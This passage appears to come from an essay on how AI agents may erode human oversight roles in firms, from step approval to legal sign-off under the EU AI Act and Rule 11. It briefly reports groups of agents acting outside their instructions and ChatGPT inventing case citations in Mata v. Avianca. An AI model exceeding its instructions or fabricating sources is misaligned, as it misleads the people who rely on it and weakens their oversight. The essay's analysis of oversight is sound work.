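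Human review should last longer for work that tests can't check, such as a new claims letter or a pricing plan, at least where someone still has time to do it.

### Managers of people and managers of agents

In October 2024 the research firm Gartner predicted that through 2026 a fifth of organisations would use AI to flatten their structure and eliminate more than half of their middle-management positions. With a few weeks of 2026 left, the evidence points to a much smaller effect. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than 80% of executives reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity. The rest reported effects of every kind and size, so firms that had cut half their middle managers must have been rare.

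Firms also cut managers for reasons other than AI. In September 2024, before Gartner's forecast, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, asked for at least 15% more individual contributors per manager, saying this would reduce bureaucracy. Counting all lost management jobs would therefore overstate AI's effect.

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* works out when AI would make a firm flatter. Suppose a firm has 1,000 front-line workers and each manager supervises ten people. It needs 100 managers for the workers, ten to supervise those managers and one at the top, or 111 in all. With one fewer layer, it needs only 33 managers, but each has to supervise about 32 people. The paper concludes that AI does not add layers if a firm with more layers than the best all-human firm could always drop one without raising its costs. That condition comes close to assuming the result. The paper is more useful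 for showing what a firm would need to check before removing a layer, including the cost of mistakes the removed managers would have caught.

In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Ethan Mollick (2026), who teaches and studies management, says he was wrong about whether agents need human managers. He had expected people to decide how to divide work among agents, much as they would when building a company, but the group of agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem changed his mind. OpenAI set the goals, divided the agents into a few groups and redirected them once, and the agents worked out the rest among themselves. On a much smaller scale, Mollick gave Codex a sentence or two about brainstorming ideas for an essay, and it started three agents. When he sketched three teams, it started thirteen.

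The investor Kai-Fu Lee (2026) takes the other side in the title of *AI agents need middle managers too*. He also argues that roles built to move and reconcile information inside a company must change once that work becomes cheap. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the mathematical agents shared one goal and a proof either worked or didn't. At an insurance company, the claims department wants to pay quickly, the fraud team wants more time, and the lawyers want every letter to use the same wording. Agents can carry information among the three, but someone with authority has to decide whose aim comes first.

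Mollick's later essay *The Organizational AI Gap* (2026) suggests that such decisions are becoming more common. In it, executives describe teams of two or three people who finish projects that used to take dozens, and who get in the way of the legal, marketing and sales departments as they do so. These anecdotes come from companies that adopted AI aggressively, but they still describe a shortage of coordination among people while coordination among agents is getting easier.

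Managers may also change what they do. At the company that He and colleagues studied, managers' pull requests rose by about 86% after they adopted AI, the largest increase of any group. The estimate covers only 42 managers, many of whom had presumably written little code before. A manager whose team shrinks from twelve people to four could fill the time by doing more of the work personally, and the firm may later decide that the job has become a programmer's rather than a manager's.

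### How many agents a person can follow

In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Tom Davenport (2026) thinks that a person can keep track of only a small group of agents, perhaps fewer than ten. He wants governments to outlaw large swarms because he believes that people have to do the monitoring and cannot do it at that scale. Ten thousand agents in groups of ten would need a thousand human monitors, who would still have to find out what was passing between the groups. The concern has a basis, because groups of agents have already acted outside their instructions.

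Davenport's limit of ten agents per person is a judgement, and the right number depends on what the person is watching. Nobody could approve every action of ten busy agents for long. If the agents know when to ask, a person who only answers questions from agents on separate claims can serve many more, as the span-of-control formula shows. The limit seems most reasonable for agents that work together, since someone who checks them one at a time can miss what the group is doing.

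Paul Cheek, a senior lecturer at MIT, argues for removing people from many decisions. In a book extract published by MIT Sloan as *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks*, he writes that the firms most likely to fall behind are those that keep a human in the loop for decisions a machine could already have made, though he says this does not apply to all decisions.

Davenport and Cheek agree that people are slower than agents, but Davenport would limit the agents, while Cheek would limit the checks. Competition favours Cheek's answer because skipping checks saves money. But his argument works only for a firm that knows which decisions a machine makes well, and the firm learns that by having people check some of those decisions.

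### Signing off

Some oversight roles exist because the law requires them. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring staff, judging creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, guard against trusting it too much, overrule it and stop it. Article 26 requires firms that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

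Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each result. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For most other uses, one trained person could in principle oversee a system that makes thousands of decisions a day.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. This gives firms in Europe some freedom to reorganise oversight before Article 14 limits what they can do.

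Rules for professions can be stricter, because they apply to each document. In American federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every filing for a client. By signing, the lawyer certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe the legal arguments have a proper basis and the factual claims have, or are likely to have, supporting evidence. If the certification turns out to be false, the court can penalise the lawyer and normally holds the law firm jointly responsible.

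The 2023 case *Mata v. Avianca* shows how the rule works when AI does the research. One lawyer used ChatGPT to find precedents, several of which did not exist, and a colleague signed the filing without reading the cases it cited. The judge fined both lawyers and their firm $5,000. The lawyers' offence was failing to do the checking the court was entitled to expect, not the use of AI itself.

Copying AI workers increases the number of documents waiting for a signature without increasing the number of people who may sign. If a proper inquiry takes three hours, a lawyer can sign about thirteen filings in a 40-hour week. Signing 200 AI-drafted filings in the same week would leave twelve minutes for each. AI can shorten the inquiry by finding each cited case and marking the relevant passage, but the lawyer still has to decide whether the passage supports the argument.

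### Roles that survive in name

A firm can abolish an oversight role, or keep it and give the person more than anyone could properly oversee. The two look different in employment figures but can have the same effect on the work. Suppose an insurer gives one adjuster 1,000 claim summaries to review in an eight-hour day, and each needs two minutes. The insurer can truthfully say that a person approves every claim, but the adjuster has only about 29 seconds for each.

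An oversight role that exists only in name can do more harm than one that has been abolished. If customers, regulators and colleagues believe someone is checking, they have less reason to check for themselves. The person in the role may also take the blame for errors they had no real chance of catching. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in that position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

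An approval rate can't distinguish a real check from an empty one, because a careful reviewer of good work also approves nearly everything. To tell them apart, the insurer could use Anthropic's method and slip claims with known errors into the adjuster's queue, then count how many the adjuster stops. It could also compare the time spent on each claim with the time a proper check takes, and find out whether the adjuster can refuse a claim without missing a daily target. If the role fails these tests, the oversight has already disappeared, even if the firm still pays for it.

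### A likely order

No study has compared all six roles, so any order is an inference from uneven evidence. Approving each step will probably disappear first, and in coding it has largely disappeared already. It produces the most requests per case, people do it badly, and developers of AI agents can replace it for millions of users by changing a default setting.

Checking samples of work for faults will probably be the next human role to disappear. A firm rarely needs permission to automate it, and human inspectors saw only a small part of the work anyway. Second readings of routine cases should follow. The evidence for automating them is better, but it comes from medicine, where hospitals and regulators move slowly. That evidence supports replacing the second of two human readers. When AI does the first reading, there is a stronger case for keeping a human second reader.

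Review of finished work should shrink more gradually. Firms will drop it first where tests can catch most errors. The number of reviewers may even rise for a while, as total output grows faster than the share that people review shrinks. Jobs coordinating other people should last longer still, and people are more likely to lose them because their teams have shrunk than because agents have taken over the work. The job of coordinating AI agents, by contrast, may never employ many people.

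Sign-off should last longest, because removing it usually requires a change in the law. It is also the role most likely to become a formality, because requiring a signature is much easier than ensuring that the signatory had time to read the document. Lawmakers could change that by limiting how many documents one person may sign, or by making the company liable for every error whether or not anyone signed. Under the second rule, a firm would keep human signatories only where they caught enough mistakes to cover their pay.
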